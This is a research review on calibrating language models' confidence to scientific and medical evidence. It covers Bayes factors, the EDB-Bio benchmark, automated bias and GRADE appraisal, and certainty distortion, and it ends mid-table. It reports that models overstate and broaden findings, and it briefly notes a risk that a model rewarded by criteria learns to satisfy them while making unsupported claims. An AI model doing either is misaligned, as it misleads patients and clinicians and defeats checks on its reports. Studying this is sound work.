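Training on trivia improved calibration on medical exam questions, which gives some support to the idea that a model can learn good habits from arithmetic and trivia, where answer keys are nearly always right, and apply them to medicine. But exam questions have settled answers. The findings of Yax and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar subjects, trained confidence may mostly follow how consistently the model gives the same answer. If repetition has made a model affirm the Brazil nut claim every time, a perfect answer key for arithmetic will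 do little to correct its confidence.

Under some conditions, training a model to match the answer key also trains it to match the evidence. Suppose a developer collects many claims that each rested on one small trial, and takes the key from large trials that came later. If the large trials confirmed 30% of the claims, and the model can recognize this kind of support but has no other clue to which claims are true, its best policy is to state 30% for each. Its average squared error is then 0.21, compared with 0.57 if it states 90%. The model learns how much confidence a single small trial warrants without anyone grading the evidence. A claim's popularity would affect the model's confidence only to the extent that popular claims turned out to be true more often.

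RLCR's training on HotpotQA works somewhat like this. A missing paragraph makes a right answer less likely, so the reward favours lower confidence when the evidence is incomplete. The conditions are harder to meet with research claims. As in a test built on such claims, the model must not have read about the large trials. If the same claims recur in training, the model may memorize each outcome instead of learning what the evidence for the claims has in common. Researchers also choose promising claims for large trials, so the 30% is probably too high for claims that nobody followed up.

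Even an ideal key of this kind teaches a model only to state a probability. A treatment that has helped 70 of 100 patients and one that has helped 7 of 10 can both warrant a 70% chance of helping the next patient, and no scoring rule applied to that prediction would reward the model for mentioning that the first has more evidence behind it. A developer who also wants the model to report the quality of the evidence has to train it to do so. One way is to use reviewers' GRADE levels as the key and score the probability the model gives to each level, which would calibrate it to the reviewers' judgement, including their disagreements. Another is to train the model to weigh individual pieces of evidence, as the developers of the Ibis0 model did.

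## Training a model to weigh pieces of evidence

Scoring rules train a model on the final probability it states, regardless of how it reached that probability. A model might give a claim 80% because it properly weighed the studies it read, or because it started at 80% and ignored them. Researchers distinguish these cases by comparing the model's stated confidence before and after it reads each piece of evidence.

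### The log Bayes factor

The log Bayes factor measures how much a piece of evidence changes a model's confidence in a claim. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and, after reading a study, 0.8. The odds have risen from 1:1 to 4:1, so the Bayes factor is 4. Taking 10 × log₁₀(4) gives about 6 decibans, a unit that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good introduced. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add up. A second independent study of the same strength brings the total to 12 decibans, or odds of 16:1, a probability of 0.94. Evidence against the claim has a negative value.

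The measure does not depend on the model's starting probability. Multiplying the odds by 4 raises a probability of 50% to 80% but raises 1% to only 4%, and both changes are 6 decibans.

In an ideal update, the Bayes factor equals the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Suppose a ten-person study would report a fall in LDL cholesterol with probability 0.6 if a serving of Brazil nuts lowers it, and 0.3 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, or about 3 decibans, so the study should raise the probability that the nuts lower LDL from 10% to about 18%.

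### EDB-Bio and the Ibis0 models

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a test of how well a model weighs pieces of evidence. It contains 96,000 biological hypotheses for training, each taken from a real experiment whose result the model does not see. The model reads up to 16 results from other experiments and states the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis.

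| Domain | Typical hypothesis | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and cancer cells | A drug makes a gene more active in one line of cells | The same drug's effect on that gene in other cells |
| Gene knockouts | A line of cancer cells needs a gene in order to grow | The effect of removing that gene from similar cells |
| Human genetics | A genetic variant raises a trait such as height | Links between the trait and other variants in the same gene |

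One hypothesis is that a line of mesothelioma cells needs the gene DIS3L. The hypothesis is supported if removing the gene scores −0.5 or lower on a scale where 0 means no effect on growth and −1 is as lethal as losing a typical essential gene. The model's evidence is that removing DIS3L from two other mesothelioma lines scored −0.25 and −0.45. Both scores miss the threshold, the second only narrowly, so a sensible forecast would be below 50% but well above zero. The hidden result did not support the hypothesis.

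This design takes its answers from measurements rather than popular articles, but it defines "supported" narrowly. In the drug domain, about two thirds of the unsupported hypotheses had an inconclusive result, so the model is predicting whether an experiment's result will cross a threshold, which is not quite the same as predicting whether the claim is true.

The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and called them Ibis0. The first states a probability immediately, and the second reasons before stating one. Both earn a reward based on the Brier score. The third, the classifier, outputs a number instead of writing text and was trained with the logarithmic score. The table shows results on 6,000 new hypotheses.

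| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3, answering directly | 0.334 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Ibis0, answering directly | 0.193 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.07 | 0.82 |

In July 2026, the researchers tested two leading commercial models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5. Both ranked the hypotheses much better than chance but had worse Brier scores than a forecaster who always said 50%. Training improved Qwen3's calibration and its ranking.

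The commercial models did badly mainly because their probabilities were too low. This may be less of a fault than it looks, because the researchers chose hypotheses so that half were supported, while in the original data only about 9% of drug measurements are significant and about 10% of gene knockouts show that the cells need the gene. A model that started at 9% and correctly multiplied the odds by 4 would reach 28%, whereas starting from the test's 50% would give 80%. In genetics, where the data come from a catalogue of mostly positive findings, Claude Opus 5's calibration error was only 0.08, compared with more than 0.30 in the other two domains. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their ranking worse.

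Igoe and colleagues also rescaled every model's probabilities with a simple formula fitted to known outcomes in the same domain. This lowered Claude Opus 5's Brier score to 0.200, close to the rescaled score of 0.192 for the version of Ibis0 that answers directly. Most of that version's advantage over Claude Opus 5 therefore came from how its probabilities were scaled. The classifier kept a clearer lead, at 0.171.

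Some of the classifier's success also had little to do with weighing evidence. In genetics, it gave the correct side an average probability of 73% before it saw any results, and 16 results added only 5 points. On gene knockouts, it started near 50% and gained 18 points, so that domain is a better test of weighing evidence.

### Whether the updates are the right size

Igoe and colleagues judged the size of the updates by comparing each change in a model's stated odds with the corresponding change in how often the hypotheses were supported. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a lower slope means the model overreacts. Every model had a slope below 1, ranging from 0.13 for the untrained Qwen3 answering directly to 0.89 for the Ibis0 version that answers directly. With a slope of 0.13, a model that moves from 50% to 80% should have moved only to about 55%. The classifier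 had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41, so a model can forecast well and still overreact to evidence.

These slopes exaggerate the overreaction of models that answer in text, because each probability was a single random sample and part of the difference between two samples is noise. The slope of 0.89 also leaves out the 68% of steps at which that model repeated its previous number. Repeating it was often reasonable, since 88% of the results in the drug domain were inconclusive, but the slope doesn't measure whether the model did so at the right times.

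*AutoDiscovery* (2025) reports a more extreme overreaction in a single diagnostic example. A model received 25 facts supporting a claim it already strongly believed and 25 facts against it. If the two sides were equally strong, they should have cancelled out and left the model's confidence roughly where it was. Instead, its confidence fell to 0.51, while a formula that combined the earlier belief with the evidence gave 0.74.

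The right size of an update also depends on how much evidence came before it. The same few failures should lower a model's confidence in a treatment less if it was tested on 100 patients than if it was tested on ten. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a model reads a record of coin tosses, then reads 8, 16 or 32 new tosses and predicts the next one. EDB-Bio does not separately test the weight of the earlier evidence.

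For artificial tasks like coin tossing, developers can calculate how confident a model should be after each observation and train it to match. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues found in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) that this produced nearly ideal updating, while ordinary training on the true answers fell short. A true answer shows only which option was right, not how confident the model should have been. Nobody can calculate the ideal confidence for most medical research, though, so developers would have to test whether what a model learns on artificial tasks carries over to real studies.

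### Order, combination and relevance

The order in which a model reads the evidence should not affect its conclusion. Igoe and colleagues put the same strong result at different positions among ten results. When it came first, the classifier's final confidence was 1.0 deciban higher than when it came later, enough to raise it from 50% to 56%. The effect was only 0.2 decibans for the Ibis0 version that answers directly. Claude Opus 5 and the Ibis0 version that reasons first were about 0.3 decibans less confident when the strong result came first.

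Combining conflicting results caused larger errors. The researchers showed each model a supporting result, then an equally large opposing result, and then both together. They expected the effect of the pair to equal the sum of the separate effects. Untrained Qwen3 missed that sum by 7.5 decibans, the classifier version of Ibis0 by 4.2, and the other two Ibis0 versions by less than 1. GPT-5.6-Sol missed by 0.3 without special training.

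Adding the effects is correct only if the results are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Two articles about the same ten volunteers do not meet this condition, and a model that learned to always add the effects would count the study twice. This training might therefore worsen repetition bias, which earlier researchers tried to reduce with a separate kind of training. Igoe's team did not test repeated reports of one experiment.

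The models also differed from experts about which evidence mattered. Biologists had ranked the types of evidence by relevance, but the size of the updates made by Ibis0, which answers directly, correlated only 0.18 to 0.37 with that ranking. In genetics, all the models gave more weight than the experts' ranking warranted to the same variant's links with other traits. The researchers allow that the ranking itself could be wrong, as critics of evidence hierarchies would suggest.

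A model that can predict its own updates can also help choose the next experiment. Igoe and colleagues used Ibis0 to estimate which experiment would reduce its uncertainty most. Its first choice removed 0.155 bits of uncertainty on average, about 2.5 times as much as the best result from asking a model to choose. But they measured the uncertainty with the same classifier that guided the choice, which favours this method. The method did only slightly better than Claude Opus 5 when judged by the probability assigned to the correct answer.

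### Whether the skill carries over

The researchers also trained the classifier on two domains and tested it on the third. The table gives the Brier scores on the third domain. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

| Domain left out | Untrained Qwen3 | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and cancer cells | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Gene knockouts | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
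| Human genetics | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

Training on other domains always helped, but the trained model beat the constant forecast only for gene knockouts. Between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration carried over, but almost none of the improvement in separating supported hypotheses from unsupported ones did.

Igoe and colleagues say that the 50:50 balance of the data may explain why calibration transferred, and this seems likely. A model that had learned only that about half of such hypotheses are supported would move its low probabilities towards 50%. It would then look better calibrated in any domain with the same balance, without understanding the evidence any better.

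Evaluating the model in a new domain where 10% of the hypotheses were supported would test this explanation. A model that still gave an average of 50% would be overconfident by 40 percentage points. If it gave 50% every time, its Brier score would be 0.25, compared with 0.09 for always giving 10%. Without such a test, there is little reason to expect training on cell biology to make a model's confidence about nutrition match the evidence.

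### Conflicting, irrelevant and incomplete evidence

*From Evidence to Belief* tested three simpler rules about evidence, called axioms of confirmation. Evidence for a claim should raise its probability, evidence against it should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. The study gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different passages in the prompt. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions from the study.

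| Passage in the prompt | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Full supporting passage | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of that passage | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Full passage plus false statements that contradict it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| False statements only | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Passage from another question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

GPT-4o's confidence changed sensibly with the supporting and incomplete passages. Adding contradictions to the full passage barely lowered its confidence, perhaps because it could already answer many of the questions without the passage. An irrelevant passage lowered its confidence more than false statements did, which breaks the third rule. Irrelevant passages from a completely different subject affected the models less.

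The test is flawed because each confidence value refers to whatever answer the model gave, and the evidence could change that answer. On mathematics problems, false reasoning raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. The model may have dropped its original answer and become sure of a new one, which would not break the rule about evidence against a claim. The researchers would have needed to ask about the same answer before and after presenting the evidence, as EDB-Bio does with its hypotheses.

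The models in that study are also old, but Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) still found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt. They tested both whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other and whether those probabilities matched a known correct result.

### Supervising answers with evidence grades

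A more direct approach would be to give a model claims with evidence grades and train its stated confidence to match the grades. No published study seems to have done this. The closest studies reward a model for finding or using good evidence.

*Med-R³* (2025) describes a medical model whose reward depends partly on the types of study it retrieves. Systematic reviews rank highest, followed by randomized trials, cohort studies, case-control studies and expert opinion. The reward encourages the model to look for stronger studies, but it does not score how confident the answer sounds. It also relies on a fixed hierarchy, so it has the problems that critics of such rankings have pointed out.

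Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, rewarded two small models for each step in answering a medical question: stating the question clearly, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and checking the conclusion. Another language model judged the steps against 15 yes-or-no criteria that clinicians helped develop. The larger model's score for appraising evidence rose from 26.1 to 48.5 out of 100. The model's accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 56.5% when it was trained only on whether the final answer was right.

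This gain suggests that developers can reward a model for how it handles evidence without sacrificing accuracy. But "appraising" here means judging whether a passage is relevant and supports the answer. The experiments did not measure calibration. The researchers also warn that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while making unsupported claims.

Tayebi Arasteh built a corpus of graded claims but did no fine-tuning. Developers could train a model on these claims. However, simple word counts predict the labels well, so the model might learn to recognize a style of writing instead of weighing evidence.

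Training on successive versions of the same systematic review could avoid this. A developer could show a model the evidence in the earlier version, ask for the probability of each GRADE level, then add the new trials and ask again. The claim would keep the same wording, so style could not reveal the change in grade. Comparing this model with a copy trained only on correct answers would show whether training on the grades had helped. The developer should test both on subjects left out of training, and include popular claims with weak support.

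### Labelling pretraining text by source

Models are trained on grades only after they have been trained on billions of unlabelled sentences. Developers could instead label the text during pretraining, so the model could learn to treat a claim in a magazine differently from the same claim in a systematic review.

Several teams have tried simple labels, mainly to make training faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text, then finished training without addresses so that the model could work without them. The model learned faster, and adding a suitable address to a prompt could steer its answers. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. This is mildly encouraging, because a model could learn that one group of documents is less reliable without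 understanding the group's label.

Labeling training text for quality has had mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model given web addresses with its training text needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained normally on 100 billion, but that scores for educational quality made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that more finely graded quality scores reduced the tokens needed by the same amount, but that combining them with addresses brought no further gain. These scores rate whole documents, so a clearly written article can score highly for educational quality even if it repeats a weak claim.

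Labels can also do harm. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels did worse when a prompt was too short to reveal what kind of text it came from. This could be a problem for assistants, since people often ask about health claims in one short sentence without naming a source.

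No published study seems to have labelled pretraining text by the strength of the evidence and then measured stated confidence. A useful label would identify the original study and its size, and every article that retells the study would carry the same label. Tracing every claim in a full training set would be a huge task, but a developer could start with a few hundred health claims and continue pretraining two copies of a small open model, one on text with labels and one on the same text without them. If the labels worked, the model trained on them would become less sure of the Brazil nut claim and stay just as sure that statins lower LDL cholesterol, even when a user's question had no label.

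## Having a model appraise and report the studies it is given

An assistant can also read the relevant studies before it answers, so that it relies less on what it learned in training. The 22 models that Tayebi Arasteh tested were given only the claim, and they graded the evidence at chance level. A model with the studies in its prompt has much more information, but it has to find them, extract the results, judge their quality, and write a conclusion. It can make a claim sound too certain at any of these steps.

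### Finding the studies and extracting the results

A search can miss unfavourable studies. It can also return five articles about one study, and a model that favours repeated documents may count them as five pieces of evidence. The task is easiest when someone has already published a good systematic review. Gumus tested four open models that searched medical databases to answer 65 questions, each based on a Cochrane review from July to October 2026. Answers failed in 2.3% of cases when the model had read the review, and in 29.8% when the model never retrieved it.

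Gumus then hid the reviews for 40 of the questions, so the models had to work from the studies available to the reviewers. Average scores, out of 1, fell from 0.84–0.90 to 0.32–0.57. Even when the models could find the review, the wording of 19% to 33% of their answers did not match the certainty of the evidence, and 78% of those answers were worded too strongly. These figures are provisional because Gumus wrote the marking criteria alone and another language model applied them.

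*GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) measured the steps separately. GUIDE is a system in which language models do most of the work of writing a clinical guideline and a specialist checks it. The researchers compared its results with 12 sets of material from British eye-care guidelines, then repeated the test with a single model and no specialist.

| Measure | With a specialist | One model alone |
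|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant studies that it found and kept | 89% | 80% |
| Share of the studies it kept that were relevant | 85% | 66% |
| Data extracted correctly | 98% | 85% |
| Same risk-of-bias rating as the guideline | 83% | 70% |
| Same GRADE level as the guideline | 86% | 69% |

The difference is not due to the specialist alone, because the full system also ran two models in parallel and compared their results. But in GUIDE the specialist looked at extracted data only when the models disagreed, and the extraction errors that remained were all missing numbers that had triggered no alert.

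The main test also gave GUIDE the guideline's own material at the start of each step, so that errors in one step wouldn't carry over to the next. In ordinary use, a model that missed a fifth of the studies would then grade an incomplete body of evidence.

### Matching the conclusions of Cochrane reviews

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, took 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion, so the models did not have to search for them. The studies were provided in full where the licence allowed and otherwise as abstracts. Each question asked how an outcome with one treatment compared with the same outcome with another, and the models chose from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect, and insufficient data.

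The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference". "No difference" is a finding about the treatment, while "uncertain effect" means that the studies are not enough to settle the question. The two are easy to mix up because a small study with an inconclusive result seems at first to fit both.

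Accuracy also rose with the reviewers' GRADE rating. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every individual study supported the reviewers' answer, but only 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific scepticism. That is probably part of the explanation, but questions on which the studies conflict are harder for anyone. The reviewers could also combine the numbers statistically, which the models had to do without tools.

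The researchers also tried a prompt about the quality of evidence, which told the model to act as a Cochrane author, summarize each study's design and population, and grade the study using a table of study types. Accuracy still fell as the evidence got weaker. The prompt helped the five worst models but lowered the scores of several of the best, including DeepSeek V3, whose accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

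The table in that prompt ranked types of evidence from reviews of randomized trials down to expert opinion. It distinguished good trials from poor ones only by the width of their confidence intervals and a brief mention of "low-quality" trials, so it gave a model little help in spotting missing data or a badly chosen outcome. A prompt that went through GRADE's five reasons for rating down might work better. Maida and colleagues improved GPT-5.2's wording with a single instruction, but the model had to match its wording to existing ratings, which is easier than producing the ratings.

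Another limit of the benchmark is that it does not test whether models can tell "may reduce" from "reduces". If the reviewers had written that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, the correct answer was "lower", so a model could state every low-certainty finding as fact and lose no marks. The results do show how often models recognize that evidence is too poor to support any conclusion.

### Rating the risk of bias

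Cochrane reviewers judge a trial's risk of bias with a checklist called RoB 1 or its more demanding successor, RoB 2. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) had four models rate 100 trials with each version and compared the results with published human ratings. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.27 and 0.39 for RoB 1 and only between 0.06 and 0.13 for RoB 2. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* lists earlier results with ChatGPT that range from 0.16 to 0.43, depending on the trials.

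These results are poor, but people do not do much better. Nyrhi and colleagues put typical agreement between trained reviewers at 0.15 to 0.20 for RoB 2. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* compared ratings from ChatGPT-o3, the original review authors, and a new panel of human raters. The median kappa was 0.33 between the model and the panel, 0.28 between the review authors and the panel, and 0.14 between the model and the review authors. Whether the model looks close to useless or about as good as a human reviewer therefore depends on whose ratings it is compared with.

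Some disagreement comes from the checklists. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) used a different checklist, designed for studies that follow groups of people over time. Models and experts disagreed most about vague items and items of the form "if so, then". Rewriting those items raised agreement. It takes little effort and would probably help human raters too.

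Models also misapply the rules. In RoB 2, a rater answers 22 questions, uses fixed rules to turn the answers into a verdict on each of five domains, and gives the trial an overall rating that generally follows the worst domain. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked whether ten models' verdicts followed from their own answers. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 98.9% consistent in working out which questions applied, but only 45.1% consistent from start to finish.

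The figures suggest that much of this problem comes from one domain, departures from the planned treatment, though Huang and colleagues describe it as a catastrophic compounding of errors. Gemini's verdicts matched its answers in 58% of cases for that domain, and in 95%, 88%, 97% and 99% for the other four. If errors in different domains were independent, all five verdicts would match in about 47% of trials, close to the reported figure, and the other four would all match in about 81%. A developer could avoid this kind of error by having the model answer the short questions and an ordinary program apply the rules.

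That would not help with wrong answers to the short questions. In a separate test using RoB 1, Huang and colleagues compared the passages models cited with those human experts cited. In 35.5% of all cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right rating but cited a passage that poorly matched the experts'. The researchers call these blind guesses, which may be too harsh, since a trial report often mentions the same fact twice. When Gemini found the right passage, it gave the wrong rating 18.6% of the time.

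Models can be too strict or too lenient when they appraise research. Most of the models in the study by Nyrhi and colleagues were too strict, and found at least some concerns in the majority of trials. But *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* describes two studies in which models rated the quality of whole guidelines higher than human appraisers did, sometimes giving credit for steps that the guideline never mentioned. A developer therefore can't fix automated appraisal by shifting every rating in the same direction.

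### Rating the whole body of evidence

GRADE combines the risk-of-bias ratings of individual trials with four other considerations, so errors in those ratings can make an automated GRADE level wrong. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) tested URSE, a program that applies a simplified version of GRADE, on 115 Cochrane reviews. URSE gave the same level as the human raters in 63.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.44. It was 97% accurate on imprecision, which it judged from the number of participants, but only 73% accurate on risk of bias.

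GUIDE shows a similar pattern. With a specialist's help, it matched the guideline on more than 90% of ratings for imprecision but only 83% for risk of bias. Deciding whether missing patients could have changed a result is harder to automate than counting participants or comparing an interval with a threshold.

The organization behind GRADE is developing its own tool, GRADErater. Its developers' paper, *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026), describes explicit decision rules used under human oversight, with generative AI to follow later. Explicit rules let people see why the program lowered a level. But, as with Core GRADE's flow charts, following them mechanically can give levels that experienced raters would reject.

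### Summaries that go beyond the study

A model that has appraised the evidence perfectly can still overstate it in the final report. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a conclusion:

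- It turns a result about particular people into a general statement. In one trial, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug an effective and safe option for such patients.
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that a factor that "was associated" with lower risk in one sample now "lowers" risk.
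- It turns a description into a recommendation, such as that doctors should consider a diet.

Overall, the odds of containing a broad conclusion were about twice as high for the models' summaries as for the abstracts. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts contained one, and how many of each model's summaries of them did. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

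| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. The accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.9 across all the models that received it. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely. The models may also have taken "accurate" to mean "authoritative". There is little evidence for either explanation.

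The measure counts some harmless changes. For example, few readers would be misled by a summary saying that a virus "is common" after infection when the abstract said it "was frequent". Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, and many of these conclusions still contained hedges such as "may". Their study is therefore better evidence that models broaden findings than that they state them too confidently.

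### Certainty distortion

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures certainty distortion, which is a change in how certain a text sounds when a model rewrites it in a way that should preserve its meaning. In one example, a radiology report mentions chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding on a patient's chest X-ray, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributes the finding to the disease without qualification.

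The researchers gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models paraphrased each sentence. Separately, they rewrote each scientific sentence as if for the *New York Times* and simplified each radiology sentence for a patient. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether each rewrite or its original sounded more certain, without knowing which was which. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, to reduce the effect of position. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that it judged more or less certain than the original.

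| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the models raised certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B did both about equally often on the scientific sentences. On radiology, GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

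Belem and colleagues next had each model paraphrase its own output five times. On the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase, but on the radiology sentences it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each paraphrase had independently raised the certainty of a fifth of the remaining sentences, the total would have been 67%, so some sentences seem less likely to change than others. Still, the increase would be a concern for a hospital that used a model to rewrite a report for the referring doctor, then for the patient, then for an insurer.

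Using a larger model did not always reduce distortion. On news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.4-nano. In a test on 500 whole abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it between 3 and 11 times as often as they lowered it. The researchers have not checked the whole-abstract version of the measure against human judgement.

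They also tested instructions to preserve the meaning, to add nothing unsupported, and to keep the original level of certainty. Together, the three instructions reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of the scientific sentences and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, which removes the overall bias. But this helps little with any one sentence if four in ten still change.

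Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, does not look like a reliable fix either. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at a temperature of zero, but Belem and colleagues found 9% to 20% more distortion, mostly towards greater certainty. The two teams tested different models and measured different things, so both results could be right.

The study's biggest weakness is that people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. When 129 people judged 240 of the pairs, their Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. GPT-5.4-mini's judgements matched the average human judgement better than a typical individual's did (a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34), so it is a reasonable stand-in for a person. But some readers would not notice many of the changes it counted, so the 75%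 figure does not measure the share of rewrites that would mislead someone.

We can be more confident that models raise certainty more often than they lower it. Random errors by the judge would add to both kinds of change and make them look more equal than they are. A judge that tended to rate any fluent rewrite as more certain would be a greater problem, but then it would be hard to explain why Llama's radiology rewrites were rated less certain.

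Belem and colleagues asked the models how strongly they believed each scientific claim, and found almost no relation between belief and the change in certainty. Calibrating a model's beliefs better may therefore do little for its summaries. Developers would have to train it separately to preserve a text's certainty, for example by penalizing rewrites that change it.

### Press offices and journalists

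People exaggerate research too. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the original papers and the resulting news stories. About 40% of the press releases gave more direct advice than the paper did, and 33% made a stronger causal claim. When a press release overstated the causal claim, 81% of the news stories did so as well, compared with 18% when it did not. Journalists probably copied much of the exaggeration from the universities, though some findings may be tempting for anyone to exaggerate.

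How models compare with people depends on which people are chosen. Peters and Chin-Yee used *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which doctors summarize new research for other doctors. Those summaries were not significantly broader than the original articles. The models' summaries of the same articles had 4.85 times the odds of a broad conclusion (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Specialists writing for specialists set a high standard, and Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices have more reason to exaggerate.

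Belem and colleagues applied their measure to real news reports of the same scientific findings. The certainty differed from the original in 23.9% of these reports, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' news versions. The comparison is rough because journalists had other information and aims, but it suggests that the models were not just reproducing the normal habits of science journalism. No study seems to have compared models with press offices on the same papers, which would be the fairest test of whether replacing a press officer with a model makes science news worse.

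### How one finding loses its hedge

A question from the benchmark by Polzak and colleagues shows how several of these errors can combine. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a trial compared two policies for pupils and staff who had been in contact with an infected person at school. Some schools sent them home for ten days, and others let them attend if they tested negative each day. The question was whether daily testing changed the number of infections. The Cochrane reviewers concluded that the effect was uncertain, but all 24 models gave a different answer.

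DeepSeek V3 made the errors in the first three rows of the table. The last two rows are invented to show what could happen if a model then summarized its conclusion.

| Step | Careful version | Version that loses the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Takes the result for all infections | Takes the result for infections with symptoms |
| Appraisal | Notes that many staff test results are missing and that the interval is wide | Mentions neither problem |
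| Conclusion | "Uncertain effect" | "No difference" |
| Summary | "One trial could not show whether daily testing changed the number of infections." | "Daily testing does not increase infections." |
| Advice | "Schools that choose daily testing should watch for a rise in infections." | "Schools should replace isolation with daily testing." |

The numbers alone were reason for some caution. The rate of infections with symptoms was 0.96 times as high with daily testing as with isolation, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.22, so the data fit anything from a quarter fewer infections to about a fifth more. Test results for staff were available from only 76% of the schools that used isolation and 83% of those that used daily testing. DeepSeek V3 had access to the full article, so the search did not cause its lack of caution.

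Once the conclusion reads "No difference", later steps have no hedge to preserve. A model that kept the certainty of every sentence unchanged would pass the error on, and comparing each rewrite with the previous draft would not reveal it. Developers should therefore compare the final answer with the studies, or at least with a record that stays unchanged after the appraisal. The record could hold the exact outcome, the interval, the GRADE level, and the reasons for any doubt, and the model could write each new version from it instead of from the previous draft. That would protect a hedge from repeated paraphrasing, but only if the model had identified the need for one when it read the trial.

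## Wording confidence so that readers understand it

An assistant that has a probability for a claim and a grade for its evidence still has to put them into words. Readers may misunderstand those words, because "likely" and "may" have no fixed meaning in ordinary English. Medicine, climate science and US intelligence have official rules for such wording, and researchers have tested some of the resulting phrases on readers.

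### Three official vocabularies

GRADE's sentences combine the certainty of the evidence with the size of the effect. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, give reviewers a set of standard statements, including these:

| Certainty of evidence | Moderate effect | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
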